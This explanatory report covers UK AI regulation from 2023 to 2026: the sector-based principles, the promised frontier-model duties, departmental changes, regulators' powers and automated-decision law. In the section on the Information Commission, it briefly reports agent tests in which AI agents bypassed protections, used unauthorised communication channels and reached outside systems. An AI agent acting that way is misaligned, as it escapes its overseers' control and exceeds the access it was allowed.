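# AI regulation in the United Kingdom: sector-based principles, the promised law on frontier models, and proposals for mandatory impact assessments

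## Background: who makes AI rules in Britain, and what was decided when

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan answers to the Financial Conduct Authority, as it would if a clerk had made the decision. An employer whose software sifts job applicants' personal data answers to the Information Commission, until recently the Information Commissioner's Office. Both are sector regulators, bodies with powers over one industry or one area of law. Leaving AI to them is called the context-based approach, because the rules depend on what people use AI for.

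A Conservative government adopted this approach in 2023. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, but promised to add binding duties for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By December 2026 ministers had not introduced a bill to do that. The European Union instead has a single law, the AI Act, which sorts AI into four levels of risk and bans uses at the top level, according to *King’s Speech*, a July 2024 explainer from the technology news site UKTN.

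Much of what ministers and companies call AI regulation in Britain is not law, and words like "requirement" and "code" appear in documents whose legal force varies widely.

### Acts, regulations, guidance and voluntary commitments

A recurring idea in the British debate is that a company with a powerful new model should let the government see how the model performs in safety tests. This obligation could take any of four forms.

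Companies' commitment to share advanced models with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests them, is currently voluntary. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A company could stop cooperating without breaking the law, though it would annoy ministers and might embarrass itself.

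Ministers could instead publish guidance, a document that tells people how to behave or how a regulator reads the existing law. Guidance does not create an offence by itself, but it can carry legal weight if an Act backs it. Some Acts oblige people to "have regard to" particular guidance, and a regulator may treat a firm's failure to follow guidance as a sign that the firm has broken the underlying law.

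An Act of Parliament is the strongest form of rule. It begins as a bill, which both the House of Commons and the House of Lords must pass and the King must formally approve (Royal Assent). An Act can create a statutory duty, name a body to enforce it and set a penalty. Before the 2024 election, Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, had this kind of force in mind when he told the BBC that a Labour government would impose a "statutory code" on sharing safety test data, UKTN reported.

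Regulations, also called secondary legislation, are laws that ministers make under powers granted by an Act. They rank below Acts but are just as binding. Some take effect only if Parliament approves them, others unless either House objects, and members can almost never amend the text. Regulations appeal to those making AI rules because they can be changed quickly. An Act could require "developers of models above a threshold" to report their test results and leave the threshold to regulations, so that ministers could move it as the technology changed. The usual objection is that Parliament then passes a law without seeing the part that decides whom it covers. Such an Act can also change very little until a minister makes the regulations.

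### How a bill becomes law, and why many do not

Parliament works in sessions, which usually last about a year, though the one that opened in July 2024 ran until the spring of 2026. Each session opens with the King's Speech, which the government writes and the King reads. The speech sets out the laws that ministers mean to pursue, but a mention in it has no legal effect, and ministers can announce an intention without having a bill ready. They can also introduce bills that the speech left out, and the 2026 speech allows for this by ending with the customary line "Other measures will be laid before you".

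A government bill is one that a minister introduces. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and normally has a majority there, so its bills rarely fail for lack of time or votes. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill 2024-26*, a guide for general readers, a government bill is almost certain to pass by the end of the session or continue into the next one.

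A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister, and it is much less likely to become law than a government bill. The Commons normally sets aside only thirteen Fridays a session for such bills, a ballot decides which MPs get priority on those days, and a few opponents can use up the time by talking. A bill that starts in the Lords also needs an MP willing to take it through the Commons. Few private members' bills pass without government support. Members still bring them, partly because ministers then have to say on the record what they object to in a drafted bill.

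By long-standing convention, a bill that has not received Royal Assent by the end of a parliamentary session falls and must start again from its first stage. The Commons can vote to carry a government bill over into the next session, but not a private member's bill. No unfinished bill survives the dissolution of Parliament before a general election. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill as a private member's bill in 2023, and it fell at the 2024 election. He introduced a second version in 2025, which fell when the long session ended in 2026.

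The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on the security of the computer networks behind essential services, matters here because ministers later chose to use it for a provision on AI. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025. On 6 January 2026, the day of its first full debate, they moved a motion to carry it over into the next session. The bill was half-way through the Commons when the session ended, and it resumed at the same stage on 14 May, the day after the new King's Speech. It went to the Lords on 17 June, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026).

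### Frontier models, developers and deployers

A general-purpose model is an AI system that can do many unrelated tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software and summarising a patient's notes. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable available at the time. A model that qualified as frontier in 2024 may therefore no longer qualify two years later. This makes the term difficult to define in a statute, which is one reason proposals for frontier laws tend to leave the definition to regulations.

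The developer builds the model, and the deployer uses it in a product, a service or a decision. A hospital that buys a note-taking tool built on another company's model is a deployer, and so is the software firm that made the tool. A company can be both, as OpenAI is when it trains a model and offers it to the public as ChatGPT.

Law organised by sector deals mostly with deployers, and it does so reasonably well when an AI system has one job. A general-purpose model is harder to fit in. Suppose that a model tends to invent figures when it summarises long documents. The fault shows up in a bank's loan files, in a hospital's discharge notes and in a council's housing decisions. Each regulator sees its own slice of the problem and can act against the organisation in front of it. But the fault is in the model, the deployers probably cannot inspect or retrain it, and for the most part no regulator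 supervises the developer for the quality of the model itself. (Data protection law is a partial exception, since it applies to developers that use personal data in training.)

Some of the harms that worry governments most do not belong to any sector. Sector regulators do not supervise a criminal who uses a chatbot to help write malicious software. Another such harm is loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operator can no longer adequately monitor, direct or stop. If this happens inside the developer's company before deployment, no sector regulator has an obvious role.

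There is a good argument against putting every use of AI under one set of rules. The same model can be harmless in a recipe app and dangerous in a hospital, and health regulators are the people who understand hospitals. Eleanor Lightbody, chief executive of the legal AI company Luminance, told UKTN in 2024 that a "one-size-fits-all approach" risked being rigid and soon out of date. The argument is weaker against what Labour promised, which was a narrower set of duties for a handful of developers, covering only the model's own capabilities and safeguards.

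### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **February 2023.** Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, creates the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).
- **March 2023.** DSIT publishes a White Paper on AI, a formal statement of government policy. It gives regulators five shared principles to apply and proposes no new AI law.
- **November 2023.** Sunak hosts an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and founds the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.
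- **July 2024.** Labour wins the general election under Keir Starmer. The King's Speech says the government will seek to legislate for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models".
- **February 2025.** Ministers rename the institute the AI Security Institute.
- **January 2026.** The technology secretary writes to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for safe AI-powered innovation by May.
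- **13 May 2026.** The new King's Speech contains no AI bill.
- **July 2026.** Andy Burnham, also Labour, forms a government and abolishes DSIT.
- **October 2026.** The government announces a package of AI security measures on the 12th. A week later it tables an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), published in May, lists 37 bills and draft bills, including one on ticket touts and one on hotel levies, but none specifically on AI. The closest are the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the Regulating for Growth Bill. The latter's stated aim is to reduce "the burden of unnecessary regulation through innovation", which suggests it is not intended to create new duties.

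The departments changed when Burnham became prime minister, but the governing party did not, so ministers are still answerable for the 2024 promise. They have not kept it or plainly dropped it. In a letter to a Commons committee chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### Which departments hold AI policy now

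DSIT no longer exists, though almost everything written about British AI policy between 2023 and mid-2026 names it as the department in charge. Burnham divided its work among three parts of government, and more than one part of government now handles AI policy.

The centre of government took the largest share of responsibility for AI. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the others, according to the official fact sheet of 22 July 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*. Some accounts instead name the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that brings together 10 Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office, so the two descriptions differ less than they seem to. The new body also houses an AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief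 scientific adviser. The government launched the taskforce on 24 July in the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

The rest emerged slowly. On 8 September, three cabinet ministers wrote to MPs to explain which department was responsible for what (UK Parliament, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) has AI growth, investment and infrastructure (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) has cyber security, digital government, online safety and oversight of the technology sector. A few policy areas still had no department responsible for them. Ministers expected to settle these by the end of September (MLex, *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry*,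 2026).

Nobody in this list has "AI regulation" as a title, but in practice the subject seems to belong to Kanishka Narayan. He was a junior minister at DSIT and is now minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and BIST, with a right to attend cabinet. The September letter on the government's approach to regulation came from his Cabinet Office address. But the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill began as a DSIT bill, and DCMS is now responsible for cyber security. The Cabinet Office issued the October security package, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), jointly with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and DCMS.

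Ministers defend the break-up by saying that technology is not a separate sector of the economy and belongs wherever it can do most good. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, disagrees. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argues that DSIT could look at AI as a whole, whereas the new AI minister's responsibilities are split between two departments. Dunlop adds that neither department runs the Government Digital Service, which now includes the government's incubator for AI tools.

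Dunlop is mainly worried about getting AI into public services, but the point may apply with more force to regulation. A system that divides responsibility for AI among many regulators needs someone to coordinate them, and DSIT had that role. Narayan (2026) explained in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the 19 regulators were asked in the January 2026 letters to draw up their plans with DSIT and then report every year. The plans were due in May, and DSIT no longer existed by the end of July. A unit close to the prime minister could in principle press regulators harder than DSIT did, though it will have much else to do.

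### What is law and what is not

The table gives the legal position of each instrument that later sections examine. An impact assessment here means a documented study of whom an AI system may affect, how it may harm them and what its owner will do about it. It differs from the cost-benefit paper that accompanies a government bill. The entry for the AI amendment is based on Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, which reported that regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

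| Instrument | Kind | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law that regulators apply to AI, such as data protection, equality and financial services law | Acts and regulations | In force and binding |
| The five principles of the 2023 White Paper | Government policy | No statutory force of their own |
| AISI's testing of models before release | Voluntary agreements | Developers have no statutory duty to take part |
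| Duties on developers of the most powerful models | Promise in the 2024 King's Speech | Not law; no bill introduced |
| AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Amendment to a government bill | Tabled 19 October 2026; no force before Royal Assent, with regulations to follow |
| Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill | Private member's bill | Not law; the 2023 and 2025 versions both fell |
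| Data protection impact assessments | Statutory duty | In force, for high-risk uses of personal data |
| Mandatory impact assessments for AI in general | Proposal | Not law |
| New powers over advanced AI that MPs and peers want | Proposals | Not law |

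## The 2023 design: five principles applied to uses of AI

The arrangements that Labour inherited in 2024 go back to two papers. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) in July 2022 and received more than 130 responses. In March 2023 the new DSIT published the White Paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which drew another 409 written responses. Ministers answered these in February 2024 in a second paper titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024).

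Businesses had complained mainly about uncertainty. Plenty of British law already applied to AI, but Parliament had written hardly any of it with AI in mind, and firms could not always tell which parts applied to them. In 2022 officials illustrated the problem with an imaginary start-up that runs customer service on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to generate its own. The firm would like to move into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice, but holds back because it assumes that complying with each regulator will be expensive. Ministers responded by giving every regulator the same short list of aims and letting each interpret them for its own field.

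### Two traits in place of a definition

In 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport considered two approaches to defining AI and rejected both. The first was a fairly fixed definition like the one in the EU's draft law, but British ministers thought this too crude to capture the range of AI's uses. The second was to have no common definition and let each regulator decide. Businesses and the public would then have had no consistent idea of what the rules covered, and the courts might have ended up settling the question case by case.

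Ministers instead described AI by two traits, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity means that a system learns from data, finding patterns that people often cannot see, and may do things its programmers never planned. This makes its results hard to explain. Autonomy means that a system can make decisions without a human intending each one or staying in control throughout, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. Ministers chose these traits because they cause problems for regulators, and hoped that they would also cover technologies not yet invented.

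The description covers a wide range of systems. Officials' examples include customer service chatbots, image generators, self-driving cars and software that sorts patients by urgency. The description also covers large language models.

Software that only follows rules a programmer wrote seems to fall outside the definition. A council might rank housing applicants with a program that gives fixed points for overcrowding and illness. That program does not learn, so it is not AI in this sense, although a mistake in the points could deny a family a home. Equality law and the ordinary law on public decisions still apply to it. A bank's scoring formula is harder to place if the bank derives it from past loans and then leaves it unchanged for years. The formula came from data, but it may be short enough to print on a page and explain to a customer. Both traits come in degrees, and the White Paper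 sets no threshold for either.

This vagueness was partly deliberate. Regulators were free to write more detailed definitions for their own fields, and the government would watch for clashes between them. The vagueness also did little harm while no legal duty depended on the definition. An Act that placed duties on "AI systems" would need a more precise definition, because companies would have to know whether they were breaking the law.

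Ministers also left some subjects out of the framework, including access to data and computing power, sustainability, and the dispute between AI developers and copyright owners. The Ministry of Defence already had its own AI principles, and the White Paper kept open the possibility of exemptions for areas such as national security.

### What the principles ask of regulators

The government chose not to assign a risk level to any whole sector or technology. It gave the example of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and waterworks, where a fault in some AI systems could be disastrous but a system that looks for scratches on machinery poses little danger. It did not think both should face the same rules. It also wanted regulators to consider what people lose when AI isn't used, such as a better diagnosis for a patient.

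The five principles were meant to keep this approach consistent. They build on principles agreed at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The 2022 paper listed six, and the White Paper merged two of them into "safety, security and robustness".

Under that first principle, AI systems should work reliably and resist attack for as long as they are in use. Every regulator has to judge how likely AI is to endanger people in its field, even if safety is not normally its main concern. It should point firms to a way of managing risk and to good practice in cyber security, and it may require them to test their systems regularly.

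In the principle of "appropriate transparency and explainability", transparency means telling people that an organisation is using AI, and how and why. Explainability is the extent to which someone can follow how a system reached its result. Regulators should set out what information firms must give about a system's purpose, data and logic, and about who is responsible for it. How much is appropriate depends on the risk, what is technically possible and who needs the information. For example, the engineer who designs a self-driving car needs far more detail than the passenger, and after a crash the regulator may need nearly as much as the engineer. In 2022, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport suggested that regulators might ban decisions that nobody can explain in some high-risk settings, such as tribunals, but the White Paper left that suggestion out.

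Fairness has the most existing law behind it. AI should not undermine people's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair results in markets. Each regulator has to work out what fairness means in its sector and where it matters. If an AI decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, the regulator should consider making the organisation responsible justify the decision to that person.

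Under the accountability and governance principle, regulators have to establish which organisation is responsible for complying with the rules and how it can prove that it does, for example by keeping records of important decisions, carrying out impact assessments or allowing audits. This principle was also softened, although ministers described the revised principles as stronger. In 2022 the principle was that liability "must always rest with an identified or identifiable legal person", meaning a human being or a company. In 2023 the wording was "clear lines of accountability", and the UK government said it was too soon to change how the law shares out liability.

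The last principle, contestability and redress, is that people should be able to challenge a harmful AI decision "where appropriate". Regulators should tell people where to complain and encourage firms to offer informal ways to do it. The White Paper created no new rights or routes to compensation. The UK government reported in 2024 that most respondents to its consultation thought the existing routes inadequate. They said that people often cannot tell that AI has harmed them and that going to court costs too much.

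The principles can also conflict. To check whether a system treats ethnic groups equally, a firm may need data on its customers' ethnicity, which it would otherwise have good reason not to collect. The White Paper left regulators to decide which principle should take priority.

### One language model, three uses

Suppose a company licenses the same language model to three customers. An online shop uses it to write summaries of product reviews, a lender uses it to screen loan applicants, and a health app uses it to tell people what their symptoms might mean.

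| Use | Main regulators | Main law |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising shop reviews | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), local trading standards officers | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 |
| Screening loan applicants | Financial Conduct Authority, Information Commission, Equality and Human Rights Commission | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, data protection law, Equality Act 2010 |
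| Advising on symptoms | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Information Commission | Medical Devices Regulations 2002, data protection law |

The shop has the least to worry about. If its summaries leave out complaints and customers buy things they would otherwise have avoided, it may be breaking the consumer law against misleading them. The 2024 Act replaced the 2008 regulations that the White Paper listed, and it lets the CMA fine firms without going to court. But the shop doesn't need anyone to approve the summaries in advance, and the likely harm is minor, such as a customer buying a poor kettle.

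One of the White Paper's examples of risk is a credit tool that learns from biased data and leads a lender to offer different terms according to race or gender. The lender would face three regulators at once, because the tool could break both the Equality Act and the data protection rule that organisations must use personal data fairly, and the Financial Conduct Authority has its own rules on how lenders treat customers. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport noted in 2022 that the data protection regulator can fine those who break data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot issue fines for breaches of equality law.

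The rules that apply to the health app depend largely on what its maker says it is for. Software intended to diagnose or treat illness generally counts as a medical device, and its maker must meet safety requirements before selling it. A general chatbot may fall outside those rules if its developer says it is not for medical use, even though people will ask it about symptoms such as chest pain.

### The duty that never came

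Ministers issued the principles as policy rather than law because they feared that "new rigid and onerous legislative requirements" would hold back innovation and slow the government's response to changes in the technology. In the 2022 paper, they had also encouraged regulators to try guidance or voluntary measures before anything stricter.

Regulators get their powers and purposes from Acts of Parliament, and a White Paper cannot add to them. Some regulators told the government that they lacked a statutory basis even to consider the principles.

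The proposed remedy was a statutory duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. Such duties, which are common in British law, require a public body to consider something properly and to be able to show that it did, but they do not dictate the decision. A regulator could have considered the fairness principle, concluded that its sector needed no action, and still complied with the duty. The White Paper promised the duty only "when parliamentary time allows", and only if monitoring showed a need.

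Most respondents to the consultation's question on the duty supported it, according to the UK government's 2024 response. Nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more money and skills to carry it out. About a third wanted additional legal measures, and many of them suggested wider powers for regulators. Ministers said they still expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, but that doing without it "currently offers critical adaptability". They would decide after reading the plans they had asked regulators to publish by 30 April 2024.

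The Conservatives had not introduced the duty by the general election in July. Labour has not introduced it either, and the legislation it promised was aimed at developers. No Act requires regulators to have due regard to the five principles, but some accounts still imply that one does. The law firm Pinsent Masons, for example, wrote that regulators "must" do their work on AI "with due regard to five cross-sector principles".

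Lord Holmes, whose private member's bill would have given several of the principles legal force, told the Lords in March 2024 that if the principles "are good enough to be in the White Paper, we should commit to them", according to Hansard. The due-regard duty would have been a weaker commitment than that. It would have given hesitant regulators permission to act, which some of them wanted, but it would not have given the power to fine to regulators that lacked it.

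### The central functions

The UK government gave "central functions" inside government the job of coordinating regulators and finding the gaps between them. It ruled out a new AI regulator, which it thought would get in the way of the existing ones.

Risk monitoring was the most developed of these functions. A central team would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, rank them, and look for any that no regulator was dealing with. For those, it could suggest a remedy, such as widening a regulator's remit. The White Paper also included unlikely but very serious dangers in this work, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). By February 2024 DSIT had recruited a team and promised to consult on the register that year.

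A coordination team would look for regulators that interpret the same principle in conflicting ways, and encourage them to publish joint guidance. In the White Paper's example, a recruitment company that uses software to shortlist candidates would have one document to follow where it might otherwise have had three. Some of the structure for this already existed in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the data protection regulator and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The 2024 response added a steering committee of officials and regulators.

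Horizon scanning meant talking to researchers and companies about upcoming developments, so that the risk team would not always be reacting to products that had already been released.

The White Paper also promised a sandbox, a scheme in which firms develop a new product with a regulator's help, sometimes under relaxed rules. The Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox had worked with more than 800 businesses and, by one estimate, got them to market 40% faster on average. Ministers planned to start the AI sandbox in a single industry with several regulators, and to offer advice rather than relaxed rules. In 2024 the forum launched the AI and Digital Hub, which the law firm DAC Beachcroft describes as a pilot advisory service.

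The rest of the design depended on monitoring and evaluation. Ministers had said they would legislate if the voluntary system did not work, so they needed a way to find out whether it did. In the White Paper, the government promised measures of success, possible triggers for further intervention and a published report. In its 2024 response, it was still promising to consult on the plan. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, warned that government lacked ways to measure whether oversight of AI was working (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). The warning concerned only public services, but those are the services government is best placed to examine.

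### Speed, proportion and expertise

Ministers defended the design as quick, proportionate and expert. According to Computer Weekly, the government claimed in 2024 that working through existing regulators, without a specific AI law, would keep Britain more agile than its competitors. The approach was quicker than writing a law. The EU's AI Act came into force more than three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. But the British government took more than ten months to give regulators the initial guidance on the principles that the White Paper had promised within six.

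The proportionality argument is stronger, because it would be hard for a law that classified AI by technology to distinguish the shop's review summaries from the health app's advice.

Nearly everyone who answered the consultation agreed that existing regulators were best placed to apply the principles, but many said the regulators were not ready. The UK government's research had found that many regulators lacked technical staff and knew too little about how firms in their sectors used AI. The government first considered a shared pool of experts. Because regulators had asked for help suited to their fields, the government decided in 2024 to give them £10 million to build up their own skills, which is less than £1 million each if divided among even a dozen regulators.

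Another objection was that some uses of AI have no proper regulator, a problem that money would not have fixed. In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* described "significant gaps" in the country's legal and regulatory network for AI. UKTN's *UK AI regulation has ‘significant gaps’* (2023) lists recruitment, policing and parts of the private sector among them. The Institute argued that even where data protection and equality law apply, they may often fail to protect people or give them a workable way to seek redress. It wanted ministers to consider an AI ombudsman to help those affected, and it called for the due-regard duty and more resources and powers for regulators, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute sets three tests for AI regulation*.

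Peers made related criticisms in the March 2024 debate. One Conservative had searched the government's papers for a list of all the regulators and what each regulated, but found none. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, objected to the sector-by-sector approach itself. He told the House that nineteenth-century courts had sometimes made the mistake of creating separate rules for individual markets, and he called leaving the current regulatory system in place the "fundamental flaw" in the government's plan.

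The government had answers to some of this. It had never thought regulators needed equal powers, and said so in 2022. In 2024 it promised to review regulators' powers for gaps, and repeated that it would not rush to legislate before it understood the risks. That position is reasonable for a year or two, but it becomes harder to defend the longer the review goes on, because waiting harms people who have no effective regulator.

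The most damaging objection concerned AI models themselves rather than their uses. The UK government had anticipated it, acknowledging in the White Paper that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, but it considered specific rules for such models "premature". It argued that developers could not foresee everything other firms would do with their models, and that holding developers responsible for too much of it would hamper innovation. The White Paper did suggest one possible form of monitoring, which was to require developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

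By February 2024 the government had largely accepted the objection. Its response gives the hypothetical example of a Ms Smith, whose application for a job at an accountancy firm is rejected by discriminatory software. A British company built the software on a foreign developer's model, which was trained on biased employment records. The accountancy firm would probably be responsible under equality law, even though it bought the software off the shelf and had no way to find the fault. The government concluded that the context-based approach "does not effectively and fairly allocate accountability" to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and it began to argue for binding rules on those developers.

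## How existing regulators apply the principles, and where the gaps are

The five principles have no legal force, so a regulator that wants to stop a harmful use of AI has to rely on laws that Parliament mostly passed for other purposes. Some are powerful. Ofcom, for instance, could in theory fine a large social media company billions of pounds. But each law covers only certain organisations and kinds of harm, and most have little effect until someone deploys an AI system.

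### Five regulators and their powers

The table lists the main law each regulator applies to AI and the heaviest sanctions available under it. The UK GDPR (General Data Protection Regulation) is the version of EU data protection law that Britain kept after leaving the EU.

| Regulator | Main law | Heaviest sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commission | UK GDPR, Data Protection Act 2018 | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; orders to stop using data |
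| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and the FCA's own rules | Unlimited fines; loss of permission to trade; bans on individuals |
| CMA | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover; orders to compensate consumers |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher; court orders that cut off a service |
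| MHRA | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Orders to recall a device or stop selling it; prosecution |

The Information Commission has the widest reach, because most AI systems that affect people use personal data and the Commission can act against developers as well as deployers. In October 2026 it questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about tests of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and reached outside systems. The Commission's director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". These were only enquiries, and the Commission had not found anyone in breach (Neely 2026, *AI agents*).

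The Commission announced at the same time that ten of the largest model developers had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. It also acknowledged that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising this with the government. For example, people can ask an organisation to correct or erase their data, but the organisation will find this hard to do once a model has been trained on it. The Commission is now collecting evidence for a statutory code and for guidance on agents. Courts must take such a code into account where relevant, though breaking it is not in itself an offence.

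The FCA has said it does not plan to write rules specifically for AI. It relies on rules that cover everything a financial firm does. Under its Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named executives answer personally for their part of the business, so a bank that lends unfairly cannot put all the blame on its software. The Prime Minister's Office says ministers plan to halve the regime's burden and focus it on the most senior people. The effect on AI will depend on whether the executive who oversees a bank's lending models is senior enough to stay covered.

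The FCA has less power over companies that supply AI. A company that gives investment advice or moves customers' money generally needs the FCA's permission, but one that only sells a model to a bank does not. The Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which lets financial regulators oversee some of its services. Parliament created that power to deal with threats to financial stability, such as the failure of a cloud computing company that many banks use, so it is poorly suited to a model that gives customers bad advice.

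The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treats AI mainly as a consumer law matter. On 9 March 2026 it published guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). The CMA expects staff to regularly review how an agent handles marketing, prices, refunds and complaints, as Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* explains. If an agent starts breaking the rules, the business should correct it promptly, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. A shop whose agent wrongly refuses refunds could be fined under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, although the guidance itself created no new offence.

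The CMA does not want much more law than this. It thinks sweeping new rules could be "heavy-handed", according to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*. The CMA can also be slow to deal with problems that affect a whole market. The Prime Minister's Office said in May that a market review can take over three years, and promised a bill to cut most reviews to 18 to 24 months. At the old pace, a review that began when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 might not have finished until 2026.

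The Online Safety Act, Ofcom's main law on AI, covers social media, search engines and pornography sites. Parliament drafted most of it before chatbots were common. Ofcom explained in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that, for example, search the web or let users share their output with one another. The Act did not cover some chatbots that only hold private conversations, and in February 2026 ministers promised to close that gap. Ofcom's wider plan for AI also relies on existing law and gives organisations room to experiment, according to IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI*.

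A regulator can enforce only the duties it has, as one of Ofcom's early penalties shows. In November 2025 Ofcom fined a website operator £50,000. The site used AI to make fake nude pictures of people, but the fine was for failing to check that users were adults, not for making the pictures.

The MHRA is unusual among the five because medical device law applies before a product goes on sale. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can declare their own compliance. For riskier devices, an independent organisation approved by the MHRA must first examine the evidence. Since June 2025, makers have also had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. Approval in advance can therefore work within the sector-based system. But this approval covers only products whose makers intend them for medical use, not the general-purpose models they may be built on.

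These five are only some of the regulators involved. In January 2026 ministers wrote to 19, including the Pensions Regulator, Natural England and the exams regulator Ofqual, according to DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (2026). Ministers asked them to explain how existing rules apply to AI and to make sure their approval processes work for products that contain it, MLex's *UK data, competition, financial watchdogs asked to publish AI guidance* (2026) reports. The letters were mostly about helping businesses adopt AI, and they gave no regulator any new power to stop a harmful product.

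### Decisions that software makes alone

Data protection law has special rules for decisions made without real human involvement. Parliament rewrote them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new version took effect in February 2026. The rules cover "significant decisions", which have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly serious way. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application would usually count.

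Under the old rules, an organisation could leave such a decision to software only if the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorised it, or the person gave explicit consent. The 2025 Act lifted that general restriction. An organisation can now rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own "legitimate interests" where the person's interests do not outweigh them.

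Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation can let software make a significant decision with such data if the person gives explicit consent. Without that consent, it must show that the decision is necessary for a contract or that a law requires or authorises it, and also that there is a substantial public interest in using the data.

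Whichever ground it uses, the organisation must give people information about the decisions it makes about them in this way, let them put their side, let them ask for a human to intervene, and let them contest the result. These safeguards are close to what the White Paper called contestability and redress, but they are binding.

The change may be small for a lender, which could often already argue that an automated credit check was necessary for the loan contract. It probably matters more to an employer that uses software to reject hundreds of applicants. Under the old rules, the employer might have struggled to show that it needed to make these decisions without a person. Now it can cite its legitimate interest in hiring efficiently, provided that it offers the safeguards and obeys the rest of data protection and equality law.

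The weak point is the test of whether a human was involved. Suppose the software lists 300 applicants to reject and a recruiter approves the whole list in ten minutes. If that counts as "meaningful" involvement, the law does not treat the decision as automated, and the applicants get none of the four safeguards. The Act's requirement that involvement be meaningful should rule out a rubber stamp, and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. But an applicant who receives a short rejection email cannot see how long anyone spent on the decision. Employers also have a reason to put a person at the end of the process, even if that person hardly ever disagrees with the software.

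### Suspending rules for trials

The Regulating for Growth Bill, which ministers announced in the 2026 King's Speech, deals with how regulators treat businesses and would make it easier to set some existing rules aside. Some commentary says the bill would place duties on frontier developers, but the official briefing notes from the Prime Minister's Office mention no such duties.

One part would strengthen the "growth duty", which requires regulators to consider economic growth in their decisions. It would apply to a list of leading regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency. Ministers could issue "strategic steers" that define what growth means for each regulator, and regulators would have to report on what they had done. Ministers say that safety and other core duties would still come first.

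The other part would create legal powers for sandboxes. These would let firms test products in real markets while the authorities modified or suspended laws that stood in the way, whereas the sandbox in the 2023 White Paper was to offer firms advice. The government wants to explore sandboxes for AI products that cut across several sectors, and suggests medical devices that use AI as another possibility. It promises strict controls, including protection for consumers, workers and human rights. If a trial succeeds, the bill would allow ministers to quickly make the changes to the law permanent.

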